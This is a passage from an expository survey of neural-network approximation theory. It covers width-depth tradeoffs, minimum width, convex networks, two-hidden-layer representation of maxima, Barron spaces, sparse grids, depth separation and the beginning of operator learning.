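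The difficult case is r > q, where a good approximation needs fine cells in the steep regions and coarse cells elsewhere. Earlier bit-extraction methods used a regular grid and stored a digit for every fine cell, even where the target barely changes. Siegel splits the target into components at successively finer scales. The network stores all the coarse-scale coefficients precisely and rounds the fine-scale ones so heavily that most become zero.

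The new part of the method is an efficient code for a list that is mostly zeros. For each nonzero entry, the code stores the distance from the previous one and a value of 1 or −1. An entry of 3 becomes three pairs, the second and third with distance zero. A long run of zeros may need extra pairs with value zero. The network counts down the distances and adds a value whenever the count reaches the position it is looking up. A few very large entries would take too many pairs, so a separate piecewise-linear function supplies those.

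If a list has n entries and their absolute values add up to k, with k at most n, a network of width 17 can reproduce it with a depth of order

√(k·(1 + log₂(n/k))).

The quantity under the root is, up to a constant, the number of bits that the list requires. Ignoring constants, the formula gives a depth of about 38 for a million entries with k = 100, while one digit per entry would give about 1,000.

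At a fixed width, Siegel's upper bound has the same order as the lower bound described in the previous section. It removes the logarithmic factor from Yarotsky and Zhevnerchuk's fixed-width theorem but requires wider layers. For four inputs, it uses 131 neurons per layer instead of 18.

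## How far can width replace depth, and depth replace width?

At a fixed width, the number of weights W and the depth L grow together, so a bound in terms of W alone can't separate their effects. Several later theorems let the width N and the depth L vary independently. For targets with finitely many derivatives, the error in these theorems depends only on the product NL, up to logarithms.

### Separate bounds for width and depth

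Shen, Yang and Zhang (2021), in *Optimal Approximation Rate of ReLU Networks in terms of Width and Depth*, considered Hölder functions with exponent α. They proved that networks with width proportional to N and depth proportional to L achieve an error of order

(N²L²·ln(N+2))^(−α/d).

Counting digits explains most of this formula. A fully connected network of this shape has about N²L weights. If each weight holds about L digits, as in the bit-extraction networks of the previous section, the network stores about N²L² digits. With one digit per fine cell, the cells have side about (NL)^(−2/d), and the target varies by at most about (NL)^(−2α/d) within each. To get the logarithmic factor, each weight must hold about L·ln N digits, so each layer has to recover about ln N digits instead of one.

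This logarithm makes the rate optimal. For a fully connected network, the two upper bounds on the VC dimension, W·U and W·L·log W, become N³L² and N²L²·ln(NL). At fixed width the first is of order L², and at fixed depth the second is of order N²·ln N. In both cases, the resulting lower bound on the error has the same order as the upper bound on the error. When width and depth grow together, the error bounds still match unless N is smaller than a certain small power of L, in which case they differ by at most a logarithmic factor.

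For Lipschitz functions of one input, networks with 31 hidden layers achieve an error of order 1/(W ln W), using one architecture for the whole class. Yarotsky's networks reached the same order with four hidden layers, but their architecture depended on the target function.

For targets with s derivatives, where s is a whole number, Jianfeng Lu and the same three mathematicians proved an error of order (NL/(ln N·ln L))^(−2s/d) in 2021. Yang (2024), in *On the optimal approximation of Sobolev and Besov functions*, removed both logarithms and obtained

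(NL)^(−2s/d)

for every s > 0 and all sufficiently large N and L. Yang's theorem also covers the Sobolev and Besov classes in Siegel's fixed-width theorem, under the same condition. The proof extends Siegel's code for lists that are mostly zeros to networks of varying width and depth. No construction can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors.

Width and depth matter equally in the related bounds that Lai and colleagues compare, whereas depth matters more in the bounds for analytic functions. When the first derivatives must be accurate too, the exponent becomes 2(s−1)/d. When only the function's values must be accurate, sigmoid, tanh and softplus networks achieve the same rate as ReLU networks, because they can approximate a given ReLU network with three times its width and twice its depth.

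### One accuracy, many shapes

Ignoring constants and logarithms, an error of ε requires

NL = ε^(−d/(2s)).

NL is the number of neurons, so every shape that reaches this accuracy has about the same number of them. The number of weights, W = N²L, is N times the number of neurons. Halving the width and doubling the depth therefore halves the number of weights at the same accuracy.

At constant depth, N is of order ε^(−d/(2s)) and W is of order ε^(−d/s), so the approximation rate is s/d. At constant width, L and W are both of order ε^(−d/(2s)), so the rate is 2s/d. These are the two ends of the phase diagram, and the table shows the shapes in between for the earlier example of four inputs, two derivatives and ε = 10⁻⁴, where NL = 10⁴. The entries omit constants, so a depth or width of 1 stands for a constant.

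| Width N | Depth L | Weights W | Rate p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 10⁸ | 1/2 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10⁷ | 4/7 |
| 100 | 100 | 10⁶ | 2/3 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10⁵ | 4/5 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 10⁴ | 1 |

The depths agree with those in the phase diagram. At p = 4/5, for example, the formula W^(pd/s − 1) gives (10⁵)^(3/5) = 1,000.

The constant depth in the first row must increase with the smoothness, as it does in Petersen and Voigtlaender's fixed-depth networks. By the same piece count, an error of order N^(−2s/d) requires at least s/d hidden layers. According to Yang, the 2021 theorem of Lu and colleagues shows that 108s² + 2d layers are enough, up to a logarithm in the error. For four inputs and two derivatives (d = 4, s = 2), the required depth is therefore between 1 and 440 layers.

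The constants also limit the practical use of trading width for depth. For a Lipschitz function of one input, Shen and colleagues guarantee a maximum error of 131/(N²L²·log₃(N+2)) with 81(N+2) neurons per layer and 11L + 20 layers. Guaranteeing an error of 10⁻⁴ takes either 12,615 layers of 243 neurons (about 745 million weights) or 31 layers of 39,285 neurons (about 46 billion weights). Linear interpolation needs 15,001 weights for the same error. The theorem guarantees fewer weights than interpolation only for errors below about 10⁻¹³.

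### The minimum width

If a network is too narrow, no amount of depth can compensate. Hanin and Sellke (2017) proved in *Approximating Continuous Functions by ReLU Nets of Minimal Width* that ReLU networks of width d + 1 can approximate every continuous function on the d-dimensional cube to within any positive maximum error, while networks of width d cannot.

A short argument shows why width d fails. We can replace every ReLU with a leaky ReLU, which has a tiny positive slope for negative inputs instead of zero slope, and adjust the weights so that every hidden layer's weight matrix is invertible, while changing the output on the cube by as little as we like. Each hidden layer then maps d-dimensional space onto itself, one-to-one and continuously in both directions, so the hidden layers together map the interior of the cube to an open region. The output is a linear function on that region,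 and a nonconstant linear function has no maximum on an open region. So the network's value at the centre of the cube cannot exceed its largest value on the boundary.

Suppose the target is 1 at the centre, 0 on the boundary and between 0 and 1 elsewhere. If the network's maximum error is e, its value is at least 1 − e at the centre and at most e on the boundary, so e is at least ½. The constant function ½ already achieves a maximum error of ½.

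One more neuron per layer removes the obstacle. In Hanin and Sellke's construction, d neurons carry the input forward and the last one holds a running value y. Each layer replaces y with

max(y, ℓ(x)) = ℓ(x) + σ(y − ℓ(x)),

or with the corresponding minimum, where ℓ is a linear function plus a constant. These steps extend the approximation from a small ball to the whole domain, one small piece at a time.

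For Lipschitz functions, the depth in this construction grows like ε^(−(d+1)). With two inputs and ε = 0.01, the construction uses about a million layers, ignoring constants, compared with about 100 for Yarotsky's networks of width 2d + 10. The extra depth may not be inherent in narrow networks. Yang notes that a 2024 paper by Liu and Chen achieved the optimal rate in certain cases with a width only a constant above d.

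Ren and Lim (2026), in *Low-dimensional topology of deep neural networks*, gave a topological proof that width d is too small. The proof starts with two interlocking rings in three-dimensional space. Their linking number, which counts how many times one ring winds through the other, is 1 or −1, whereas two rings on opposite sides of a plane have linking number 0. In a network of width 3, an invertible layer can change only the sign of this number. The same is true of a continuous monotonic activation, as long as the rings don't touch, because each point can slide in a straight line to its new position without the rings colliding. A layer that isn't invertible flattens space and makes linked rings intersect, and later layers cannot separate the shared points. A width-3 network therefore cannot put the rings on opposite sides of a plane, however deep it is. The same argument works for higher-dimensional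 linked shapes in d dimensions.

Folding space is one way to unlink the rings. A layer with skip connections can compute the fold |x| = x + 2σ(−x) without extra width, and non-monotonic activations such as GELU also fold space. If every hidden layer can receive the original input and feed the output directly, the minimum width falls to 1. Hanin and Sellke point out that such a network can compute the N neurons of a single hidden layer in N layers of one neuron each.

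### How the norm and the domain change the minimum width

Research on minimum width began with a 2017 paper by Zhou Lu and colleagues. As *Minimum width for universal approximation using squashable activation functions* (2025) recounts, they placed the minimum for average error on all of d-dimensional space between d + 1 and d + 4. Later work found exact values, which depend on the error norm, the domain and the number of outputs, k:

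| Error and domain | Minimum width of ReLU networks |
|---|---|
| L^p error on the cube | max(d, k, 2) |
| L^p error on all of space | max(d + 1, k) |
| Maximum error on the cube, one output | d + 1 |
| Maximum error on the cube, k outputs | between d + 1 and d + k |

Kim, Min and Park (2023) proved the first row in *Minimum width for universal approximation using ReLU networks on compact domain*. Yongqiang Cai had already proved it for leaky ReLU. The width must be at least max(d, k, 2) for three reasons. If the first layer has fewer than d neurons, the output doesn't change along some direction of the input. If the last hidden layer has fewer than k neurons, the outputs all lie in a lower-dimensional plane. The width must be at least 2 because a ReLU network of width 1 is monotone.

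Width d is enough on the cube because mistakes on a small volume add little to the L^p error. A network of width d cannot have an isolated peak, but it can have a peak with a ridge running to the boundary, and the ridge can be as thin as we like. On all of space, the ridge would have to run to infinity. Since a ReLU network has bounded slope, the ridge would have a minimum thickness and therefore infinite volume. The only network of width d with a finite L^p norm on all of space is the zero function, so the minimum width there is at least d + 1. Park, Yun and colleagues (2020), in *Minimum Width for Universal Approximation*, proved that max(d + 1, k) is enough. Their networks compress the input into a single number and then decode it into the k outputs, so they never have to carry the whole input and the whole output at once.

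Maximum error is stricter with several outputs too. With one input and two outputs, the target is a path in the plane. Networks of width 2 cannot approximate a path that crosses itself to arbitrary accuracy in maximum error, because they are limits of networks whose paths never cross themselves, while every path close enough to the target must cross itself. Maximum error therefore requires width 3, but width 2 is enough for L^p error. Kim and colleagues generalized this, showing that the minimum width is at least k + 1 whenever d < k ≤ 2d. *Minimum Width of Deep Narrow Networks for Universal Approximation* (2025) showed that this bound is exact at k = 2d for ELU and SELU, two variants of ReLU.

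### Convex networks need unlimited depth

An ordinary ReLU network on the cube has no comparable minimum depth, because one hidden layer can reach any accuracy if it is wide enough. This changes when the network must be convex. In an input-convex neural network, the weights between hidden layers and from hidden layers to the output are nonnegative, while the input can feed every layer directly with weights of either sign. Such a network always computes a convex function of its input, so its output is easier to minimise.

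With unlimited depth, these networks can approximate every convex function on the cube. *Optimal Control Via Neural Networks* (2018) proved this for Lipschitz functions. A maximum of m linear functions can approximate the target as closely as desired if m is large enough. A convex network can compute this maximum in m − 1 layers of one neuron each, using the formula for max(y, ℓ(x)) above to add one linear function ℓ per layer.

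*Convex neural networks* (Peyré, 2026) showed that with two inputs no fixed depth is enough, whatever the width. The simplest case is one hidden layer and the target f(x, y) = max(0, x, y) on the square [−1, 1]². The graph of f has three creases that start at the origin. A ReLU neuron has a crease along an entire line, and other neurons cannot cancel the unwanted half when all output weights are nonnegative.

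A combination of seven values turns this into a bound on the error. For three points p, q and r with centre z = (p+q+r)/3, let

D(h) = h(p) + h(q) + h(r) + 3h(z) − 2h((p+q)/2) − 2h((p+r)/2) − 2h((q+r)/2).

D is zero for constants and linear functions, and nonnegative for every ReLU neuron, so it is nonnegative for every convex network with one hidden layer. But at the points (−1, 0), (0, −1) and (1, 1), D(f) = 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. The absolute values of the coefficients in D sum to 12, so a maximum error of e can change D by at most 12e. The error is therefore at least 1/12.

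Two hidden layers represent this f exactly, as σ(σ(x − y) + y), but cannot approximate max(0, x, y, −x − y − ½) to arbitrary accuracy. The remaining error can be too small to see in a plot, so a convex network of fixed depth may still fit a target well. With one input, one hidden layer is enough, since the slope of a convex piecewise-linear function only increases from left to right.

*On the Depth of Monotone ReLU Neural Networks and ICNNs* (Bakaev, Brunck and colleagues, 2025) proved that a convex ReLU network needs exactly n − 1 hidden layers to compute the maximum of n numbers. If each neuron can instead take the maximum of two convex functions, about log₂ n layers are enough, because the network can compare the numbers in pairs. *A simplex-based measure of symmetry* (2026) showed that shallower networks of this second kind cannot approximate the maximum to arbitrary accuracy.

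### How much depth does an exact representation need?

Without the convexity constraint, depth could still matter for representing a piecewise-linear function exactly on all of space. Every continuous piecewise-linear function of d inputs is a sum of terms, each plus or minus the maximum of d + 1 linear functions with constants. Shuning Wang and Xusheng Sun proved this in 2005, so the question reduces to the maximum of n numbers. One hidden layer can compute the maximum of two:

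max(x₁, x₂) = σ(x₁) − σ(−x₁) + σ(x₂ − x₁).

Raman Arora and colleagues showed that ⌈log₂(d+1)⌉ hidden layers can represent any continuous piecewise-linear function of d variables, using a knockout tournament that takes maxima pair by pair. Anirbit Mukherjee and Amitabh Basu showed that one hidden layer cannot compute the maximum of three numbers. Christoph Hertrich and colleagues then conjectured that the tournament uses the fewest possible layers, which would mean that the maximum of five numbers needs three hidden layers.

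In 2025, a group that included Hertrich disproved the conjecture by computing the maximum of five numbers with two hidden layers. In July 2026, *Shallower ReLU Network Representations via Exact Linear Algebra* extended this to twelve numbers using a computer search and conjectured that two hidden layers are always enough. In October, Brunck, Hertrich and colleagues proved this in *Two ReLU Layers is All You Need*. Any ReLU network, however deep, therefore computes the same function as some network with two hidden layers. The group developed its two proofs with substantial help from AI models, and the proof assistant Lean has checked a version of one of them.

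Both proofs represent functions as shapes. The maximum of several linear functions depends only on the convex hull of their coefficient vectors. For the maximum of n numbers, this hull is a simplex, which is a triangle for n = 3 and a tetrahedron for n = 4. A sum of pairwise maxima can correspond to a parallelepiped, a slanted box. Taking the maximum of this sum and one more linear function adds an apex to the box, which gives a pyramid whose function two hidden layers can compute. Brunck and colleagues wrote the simplex as a combination of such pyramids, with positive and negative coefficients, plus shapes of lower dimension. The lower-dimensional shapes correspond to maxima of fewer numbers, so induction completes the proof.

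The weights in these networks must include fractions. Christian Haase, Hertrich and Georg Loho had proved that the original conjecture holds for integer weights. Gennadiy Averkov and colleagues extended their method to fractions whose denominators are not divisible by some prime p, and showed that computing the maximum of n numbers with such weights takes at least log_p n hidden layers. A network that computes the maximum of 100 numbers with two hidden layers must therefore have, for each of the primes 2, 3, 5 and 7, at least one weight whose denominator is divisible by that prime.

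The known exact constructions also need a very large width. *Two Hidden Layers Suffice* (Zimmermann, 2026) gives a direct construction for the maximum of n numbers, with on the order of n² neurons in the first layer and 2^(O(n log n)) in the second. For eight numbers, the formula gives 37 neurons in the first layer and about 497 million in the second, while a tournament with three hidden layers needs only 21 neurons in total.

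The best general lower bound is much smaller. Safran (2026), in *A Depth Hierarchy for Computing the Maximum in ReLU Networks*, proved that with L hidden layers the width must be at least

0.1·n^(1 + 1/(2^(L−1) − 1)),

for L from 2 up to about log₂ log₂ n. The exponent is 2 for two hidden layers and 4/3 for three. So a third layer may greatly reduce the width needed, but the bound doesn't show whether two layers really need exponential width. If a small average error is acceptable, they don't. Safran notes that two hidden layers with width of order n² can approximate the maximum to any L² accuracy, although the weights must grow as the error shrinks.

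## Which functions avoid exponential growth with the number of inputs?

For Lipschitz functions of 100 inputs, the standard rate of ε^(−d/s) gives 10²⁰⁰ weights at ε = 0.01, ignoring constants. Very deep networks that use bit extraction still need 10¹⁰⁰. The requirement remains enormous when constants are included. With 24 cells per side and a cone in each, as in the earlier example with four inputs, an architecture must shatter 24¹⁰⁰, or about 10¹³⁸, points, which takes on the order of 10⁶⁹ weights at any depth. A network of realistic size can therefore guarantee a small maximum error only if the target has more structure than a bounded slope.

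### Barron's class

One such structure concerns the frequencies in the target. Barron (1993), in *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, considered functions that are combinations of waves,

f(x) = ∫ e^(iω·x) f̂(ω) dω,

where the vector ω gives the direction and frequency of a wave and f̂(ω) its amplitude. The Barron norm adds up the amplitudes, weighted by frequency:

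C = ∫ |ω|·|f̂(ω)| dω.

If C is finite, then for every m, some network with one hidden layer of m sigmoidal neurons has a mean squared error of at most 4r²C²/m on a ball of radius r. The bound holds for any probability distribution of inputs on the ball.

If rC = 1, 4/0.01² = 40,000 neurons are enough for a root-mean-square error of 0.01, regardless of the number of inputs. With 100 inputs, this network has about 4.1 million weights. A ReLU network needs at most twice as many neurons, because two ReLUs form one sigmoidal ramp.

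The proof uses randomly chosen neurons. It first writes f − f(0) as an average of waves, where the probability of each frequency ω is proportional to |ω|·|f̂(ω)|. Each wave varies only in the direction of ω and, after rescaling, has slope at most C. Across a ball of diameter 2r, its rises and falls add up to at most 2rC, so the wave is an average of steps of height at most 2rC. Therefore f − f(0) is also an average of such steps over some probability distribution. A very steep sigmoidal neuron computes each step almost exactly.

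If we draw m steps independently from that distribution and take their mean, the expected squared error at any point x is the variance of one step divided by m, which is at most (2rC)²/m. The same bound holds after averaging over x, so at least one set of m steps has an average squared error within it. The number of inputs does not appear in the bound, just as an opinion poll's margin of error depends on the sample size and hardly at all on the population size. Barron attributes this sampling lemma to Maurey.

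The directions of the neurons must depend on the target. Barron proved that if a method adjusts only the coefficients of n fixed functions, as interpolation does, its worst mean squared error over the class cannot fall faster than n^(−2/d). With 100 inputs, halving this bound takes about 10¹⁵ (2⁵⁰) times as many functions. This is because exponentially many independent waves have the same frequency and differ only in direction, and a fixed set of functions that leaves out many of these waves approximates some of them badly.

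### How large the norm can be

The number of inputs can still enter through C. Barron calculated or bounded the norm for many kinds of function:

- A function that varies in only one direction, g(a·x) with |a| = 1, has the same norm as g, whatever the number of inputs.
- The Gaussian e^(−|x|²/2) has a norm of at most √d. With 100 inputs and a ball of radius 1, the bound gives 4 million neurons for an error of 0.01. The unit cube only fits into a ball of radius 5, which raises the number to 100 million.
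- Other functions of the distance |x| typically have norms that grow exponentially with d.
- A decision tree on d bits with n nodes has a norm of at most πnd.

A function with slightly more than d/2 continuous derivatives has a finite C on any ball, but C may still be exponentially large in d. A function can be easy to approximate even when Barron's bound is large. For example, a single step neuron computes the majority function, which indicates whether at least half of d bits are 1, but no fixed power of d bounds the sum of Fourier coefficients that Barron uses to bound C for this function.

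Schavemaker (2025), in *Does the Barron space really defy the curse of dimensionality?*, questions whether Barron functions avoid the curse of dimensionality at all. The standard rate gives an error of order m^(−1/2) when s = d/2, which means 50 derivatives for 100 inputs. Barron functions can have far fewer ordinary derivatives, but Schavemaker proved that they have a different kind of smoothness, defined by splitting a function into an angular part and a radial part. On this reading, neural networks approximate Barron functions well because the functions are very smooth in a sense that ordinary derivatives don't capture.

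### The best rates with one hidden layer

In 1996, Yuly Makovoz slightly improved Barron's rate for certain sigmoidal activations, lowering the root-mean-square error from m^(−1/2) to m^(−1/2 − 1/(2d)). For ReLU, the corresponding class contains the limits of networks with one hidden layer, normalised input weights, and output weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1. The best known error for this class was of order m^(−1/2 − 3/(2d)). *Sharp Bounds on the Approximation Rates, Metric Entropy, and n-widths* (Siegel and Xu, 2021) proved that no network with one hidden layer and bounded output weights can improve on that exponent. It also proved that Makovoz's exponent is optimal for sigmoidal activations of bounded variation.

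The ReLU class is smaller than the sigmoidal one. Guaranteeing membership through the Fourier transform requires changing the weight in Barron's integral from |ω| to (1 + |ω|)², which penalises high frequencies more heavily.

The table shows the number of neurons these rates give for an error of 0.01, with all constants set to 1. The last column applies Siegel and Xu's lower bound for methods that use the same functions for every target in the ReLU class.

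| Inputs d | Sigmoidal neurons | ReLU neurons | Fixed functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 460 | 40 | 460 |
| 10 | 4,300 | 1,200 | 2·10¹³ |
| 100 | 9,100 | 7,600 | 10¹³³ |

When the number of inputs, d, is large, both improved rates are close to Barron's, which gives 10,000 neurons in every row. The constants can also change with d. *Do Neural Networks Really Beat the Curse of Dimensionality?* (2026) states a bound for Barron spaces in which the constant depends explicitly on d.

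The theory is less complete for deeper networks. *Sharp Lower Bounds on the Approximation Rate of Shallow Neural Networks* (2021) called an analogous theory for them a major open problem. According to *Sobolev Approximation of Deep ReLU Networks in Log-Barron Space* (2026), networks with more layers achieve errors independent of the dimension on a broader class of functions than networks with one hidden layer do. *Barron Smoothness for Layers in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) treats the target function as an infinitely wide network, from which the proof samples finitely many neurons, and extends this view to the layers of deep networks.

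### Mixed derivatives and sparse grids

A different assumption limits how strongly the inputs interact. For two inputs x and y, an ordinary bound on second derivatives covers ∂²f/∂x², ∂²f/∂x∂y and ∂²f/∂y². A Korobov space also requires bounds on mixed derivatives that differentiate up to twice in each input, the highest being ∂⁴f/∂x²∂y².

Montanelli and Du (2017), in *New Error Bounds for Deep ReLU Networks Using Sparse Grids*, used this condition to leave out most of a grid. They write f as a sum of products of d tents, one per input, where a tent of level l has half-width 2^(−l). If the highest mixed derivative is at most 1, the coefficient of a product with levels l₁, …, l_d is at most

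2^(−d)·4^(−(l₁ + … + l_d)).

Products that are narrow in many directions at once therefore contribute very little. A sparse grid keeps only the products whose levels add up to at most n + d − 1. For d = 10 inputs and n = 3, it keeps 241 of the 282 million products in the full grid. The network computes the tents with ReLUs and multiplies them in pairs using Yarotsky's multiplication network.

For accuracy ε, this takes a depth of order ln(1/ε)·ln d and a number of neurons of order

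ε^(−1/2)·(log₂(1/ε))^(3(d−1)/2 + 1)·log₂ d.

The power of 1/ε no longer depends on d, but the power of the logarithm does. For ten inputs and ε = 10⁻⁶, the formula gives about 10²², compared with 10³⁰ for the standard rate with two derivatives. At ε = 0.01, it gives about 10¹³, more than the standard rate's 10¹⁰. Montanelli and Du describe the curse of dimensionality as lessened but not overcome, and note that the omitted constant also depends exponentially on d.

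The condition that the highest mixed derivative is at most 1 also becomes stricter as d grows. The theorem assumes that f is zero on the boundary of the cube. With one input, a function that is zero at both ends and has a second derivative of at most 1 in size never exceeds 1/8. Each further input contributes another factor of 1/8, so f never exceeds 8^(−d). A target of height 1 must therefore have a mixed derivative of at least 8^d somewhere. To apply the theorem, we have to divide both the target and the permitted error by at least 8^d, which multiplies the factor ε^(−1/2) by at least 8^(d/2), or 32,768 for ten inputs.

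### Compositions of functions of few variables

A target function with many inputs is easier to approximate when it combines them a few at a time. With eight inputs, for example, four functions can each take two inputs, two more can combine the four results in pairs, and a last one can combine the remaining two results. With d inputs, such a binary tree has d − 1 functions of two variables in log₂ d levels.

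Montanelli and Du summarise bounds that Hrushikesh Mhaskar and Tomaso Poggio proved for these targets. If all the functions in the tree are Lipschitz, a deep ReLU network with the same tree structure needs on the order of (d − 1)·ε^(−2) neurons, because each subnetwork approximates a function of only two variables. If the functions have s derivatives and the activations are smooth, the number is of order (d − 1)·ε^(−2/s). The corresponding bounds for one hidden layer are still ε^(−d) and ε^(−d/s).

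The constants in the deep bounds depend on how errors pass through the tree. With 128 inputs, the tree has seven levels and 127 functions, each approximated by a subnetwork with error δ. If a function's output never changes by more than the larger of the changes in its two inputs, each level adds at most δ, so the total error is at most 7δ. For a total error of ε = 0.01, each subnetwork then needs on the order of (7/ε)² = 490,000 neurons, and the whole network about 62 million. If every function can double the errors it receives, the total error is at most (1 + 2 + … + 64)δ = 127δ, and the network needs about 2·10¹⁰ neurons. This growth is only polynomial in d because a balanced tree has log₂ d levels, whereas in a long chain of such functions the error could double at every step.

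The functions in the tree must also be reasonably smooth. Mukherjee and Talukdar discuss a theorem of Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold, which shows that every continuous function on the cube is a composition of sums and continuous functions of one variable:

f(x) = Σ_q ψ_q(φ_{q,1}(x₁) + … + φ_{q,d}(x_d)), with q running from 1 to 2d + 1.

This theorem gives every continuous function a compositional structure, but that structure alone does not remove the curse of dimensionality. The functions φ are not smooth in general, and approximating them accurately can take very large networks.

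### Data on a low-dimensional surface

A target may have many inputs whose possible values fill only a small part of the cube. For example, the positions of a robot arm with two joints form a two-dimensional surface, even if 100 sensors record them. Covering such a surface takes about ρ^(−2) balls of radius ρ, compared with about ρ^(−100) for the full cube.

*Algorithmic Foundations of Deep Learning* (Kratsios, Brugiapaglia and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound that uses the dimension k of the set containing the data, where k need not be a whole number. For Lipschitz targets and L^p error ε, on the order of ε^(−2k) nonzero weights are enough. If the data lie on a two-dimensional surface, on the order of 10⁸ weights are therefore enough for ε = 0.01, even with 100 inputs. The exponent is twice the standard one for k inputs because Kratsios and colleagues chose a simple proof over the best rate.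 The constant in the bound depends on the shape of the set.

The theorem bounds the error only on the surface. Noise in all 100 inputs would spread the data into a layer around the surface, and at scales finer than the noise the data would again be 100-dimensional.

### Targets with a short algorithm

In their main theorem, Kratsios and colleagues assume that an algorithm can approximate the target function, rather than that the function is smooth. They represent the algorithm as a circuit, a fixed arrangement of elementary operations such as addition, multiplication and taking a maximum. If the circuit computes the target to within ε, they replace each operation with a small subnetwork and keep the circuit's connections. The resulting network computes the target to within 2ε, and its size depends on the circuit's depth, width and operations.

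The main example is the shortest path between two of k towns, where a direct road joins every pair. The inputs are the k(k−1)/2 road lengths. For ten towns there are 45 inputs, and the standard rate for Lipschitz functions gives 10⁹⁰ weights at ε = 0.01.

A classical algorithm needs far fewer operations. For each town j, it first sets d_j to the length of the direct road from town 1. In each round it replaces d_j with the smallest of d_j and all sums d_q + w_qj, where w_qj is the length of the road from q to j. Each round allows paths with one more road, so after k − 2 rounds every d_j is the shortest distance from town 1 to town j. Kratsios and colleagues convert this algorithm into a network with on the order of k⁴·ln(1/ε) nonzero weights, up to further logarithmic factors.

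Their quantitative theorem requires at least one activation that is not piecewise linear. ReLU is piecewise linear, but it works better in this example because it computes minimums exactly, using min(a, b) = a − σ(a − b). For ten towns, the algorithm has 8 rounds, each covering 9 towns with 8 comparisons per town, which makes 576 minimums in total. A ReLU network can therefore compute the shortest distance with no error, and its size doesn't depend on ε.

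The theorem only helps when a small circuit exists. For the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through all k towns, the algorithm that Kratsios and colleagues list takes on the order of k²·2^k operations, so the network also grows exponentially with k. Converting the circuit to a network can also add to its size. For circuits that combine multiplication with maximums, the general bound contains a factor that grows exponentially with the circuit's depth. The shortest-path result avoids this factor because it uses only additions and minimums.

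### When another layer saves exponentially many neurons

Some functions avoid exponential growth only if the network has enough layers. In 2016, Ronen Eldan and Ohad Shamir constructed functions of d inputs that networks with two hidden layers can represent with width polynomial in d. Networks with one hidden layer need width exponential in d to approximate these functions, even to a fixed accuracy.

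The target function oscillates with the distance from the origin. Two hidden layers suit it well because the first can approximate the squares of the inputs, which add up to the squared distance, and the second can then compute a function of that one number. A network with a single hidden layer can only add up neurons that each vary in one direction. The Fourier transform of each neuron is nonzero only on a line through the origin, but the target's frequencies are spread over all directions, and the number of lines needed to cover them grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

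The result depends on how the inputs are distributed. According to *Every Layer Counts* (Safran, 2026), Eldan and Shamir's proof uses a heavy-tailed distribution, so inputs far from the origin contribute to the error. Amit Daniely proved a similar separation for inputs on a product of spheres, but only against shallow networks whose weights are at most exponentially large in d. Safran and colleagues later proved one on the unit ball, with the same kind of limit on the weights. Their target's slope and the required accuracy stay fixed as d grows, so depth can have an advantage without the very steep target that Telgarsky's construction needs.

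Daniel Hsu and colleagues proved that, for inputs distributed uniformly on the cube [−1, 1]^d, a network with one hidden layer can approximate any target with a bounded Lipschitz constant to any fixed average error using a width polynomial in d. The power of d may increase as the permitted error shrinks. The exponential growth described at the start of this section therefore concerns the maximum error.

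Until August 2026, no exponential separation was known between two fixed depths when the shallower network had more than one hidden layer. Safran then proved one between L and L + 1 hidden layers for every L ≥ 1. For each L, there is a function of d inputs, with Lipschitz constant 1 and values between 0 and 1, that a network with L + 1 hidden layers of width order d⁴ computes exactly. Any network with L hidden layers of width at most 2^d/(2dL) has a mean squared error of at least 1/24 on this function. For 100 inputs and L = 1, this error bound applies to widths up to about 6·10²⁷.

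All the inputs in this theorem lie exponentially far from the origin, and rescaling them to a bounded region makes the target exponentially steep. Proving a separation without either property may be very hard. Gal Vardi and Shamir showed that, when the shallower network has at least three hidden layers, an exponential separation for sufficiently regular targets and inputs would settle long-standing questions about threshold circuits, which are networks of step neurons that take bits as inputs.

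Depth separation also holds for less extreme functions if the network must compute them exactly. Safran constructed functions with a Lipschitz constant of order √d that networks with three hidden layers can compute with polynomial width. Any network with two hidden layers that matches these functions on the whole unit cube needs exponentially many neurons in its first layer.

Krishnan and Mossel (2026), in *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs*, constructed functions of n bits that a network of constant width can compute exactly with n + 1 layers. Any network with r layers of width w that computes them exactly must satisfy w^r ≥ c·2^n for some constant c > 0. For 100 bits and ten layers, this requires a width of roughly 1,000. The bound holds only for exact computation, since threshold circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can approximate the same functions with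 exponentially small error.

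## What do the bounds become when the target is an operator?

The targets so far take a finite list of numbers as input. An operator takes a whole function and returns another function. Consider a metal rod of length 1 whose ends stay at temperatures 0 and 1, and let a(x) be its conductivity at position x. In the steady state the heat flow a(x)·u′(x) is the same everywhere, so the temperature at x is

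u(x) = ∫₀ˣ dt/a(t) ÷ ∫₀¹ dt/a(t).

The operator maps the conductivity a to the temperature u. It is nonlinear, since doubling a leaves u unchanged. For a plate or a solid block there is no such formula in general, so a computer must solve a differential equation for each a. Operator learning trains a network on known pairs of a and u so that it can quickly produce u for a new a. The same equation describes water seeping through porous rock, where it is called Darcy flow.

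For operators, ε is the largest error over a compact set K of input functions, unless stated otherwise. K might contain all conductivities whose derivatives up to some order stay below a fixed bound.

### Encode, compute, reconstruct

A network can process only finitely many numbers, so most designs have three parts. An encoder turns the input function into m numbers, an ordinary network maps these to q numbers, and a decoder builds the output function from them.

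DeepONet encodes the input by its values at m fixed points. A branch network turns these values into coefficients β₁, …, β_q, and a trunk network computes the values τ₁(y), …, τ_q(y) of q learned functions at a position y. The output at y is β₁τ₁(y) + … + β_qτ_q(y). Chen and Chen proved in 1995 that a version with shallow networks can approximate any continuous operator on a compact set of inputs, and the deep version followed in 2019.

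PCA-Net uses principal component analysis, which finds the basis functions that capture most of the variation in sample data. The m numbers are the input's coefficients in one such basis, and the q numbers are the output's coefficients in another.

The Fourier neural operator (FNO) passes functions from layer to layer. A hidden layer turns a function v with several channels into σ(Wv + Kv + b). The matrix W mixes the channels at each point, while K multiplies the Fourier coefficients of v below a cutoff frequency by trainable matrices and discards the rest. In practice, an FNO works with the values of v on a grid.

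### Three errors and a growing number of inputs

*Error estimates for DeepONets* (Lanthaler, Mishra and Karniadakis, 2021) splits the total error to match these parts. The encoding error arises because different input functions can be encoded as the same m numbers. The approximation error comes from the network in the middle. The reconstruction error remains because the decoder cannot produce every output function exactly.

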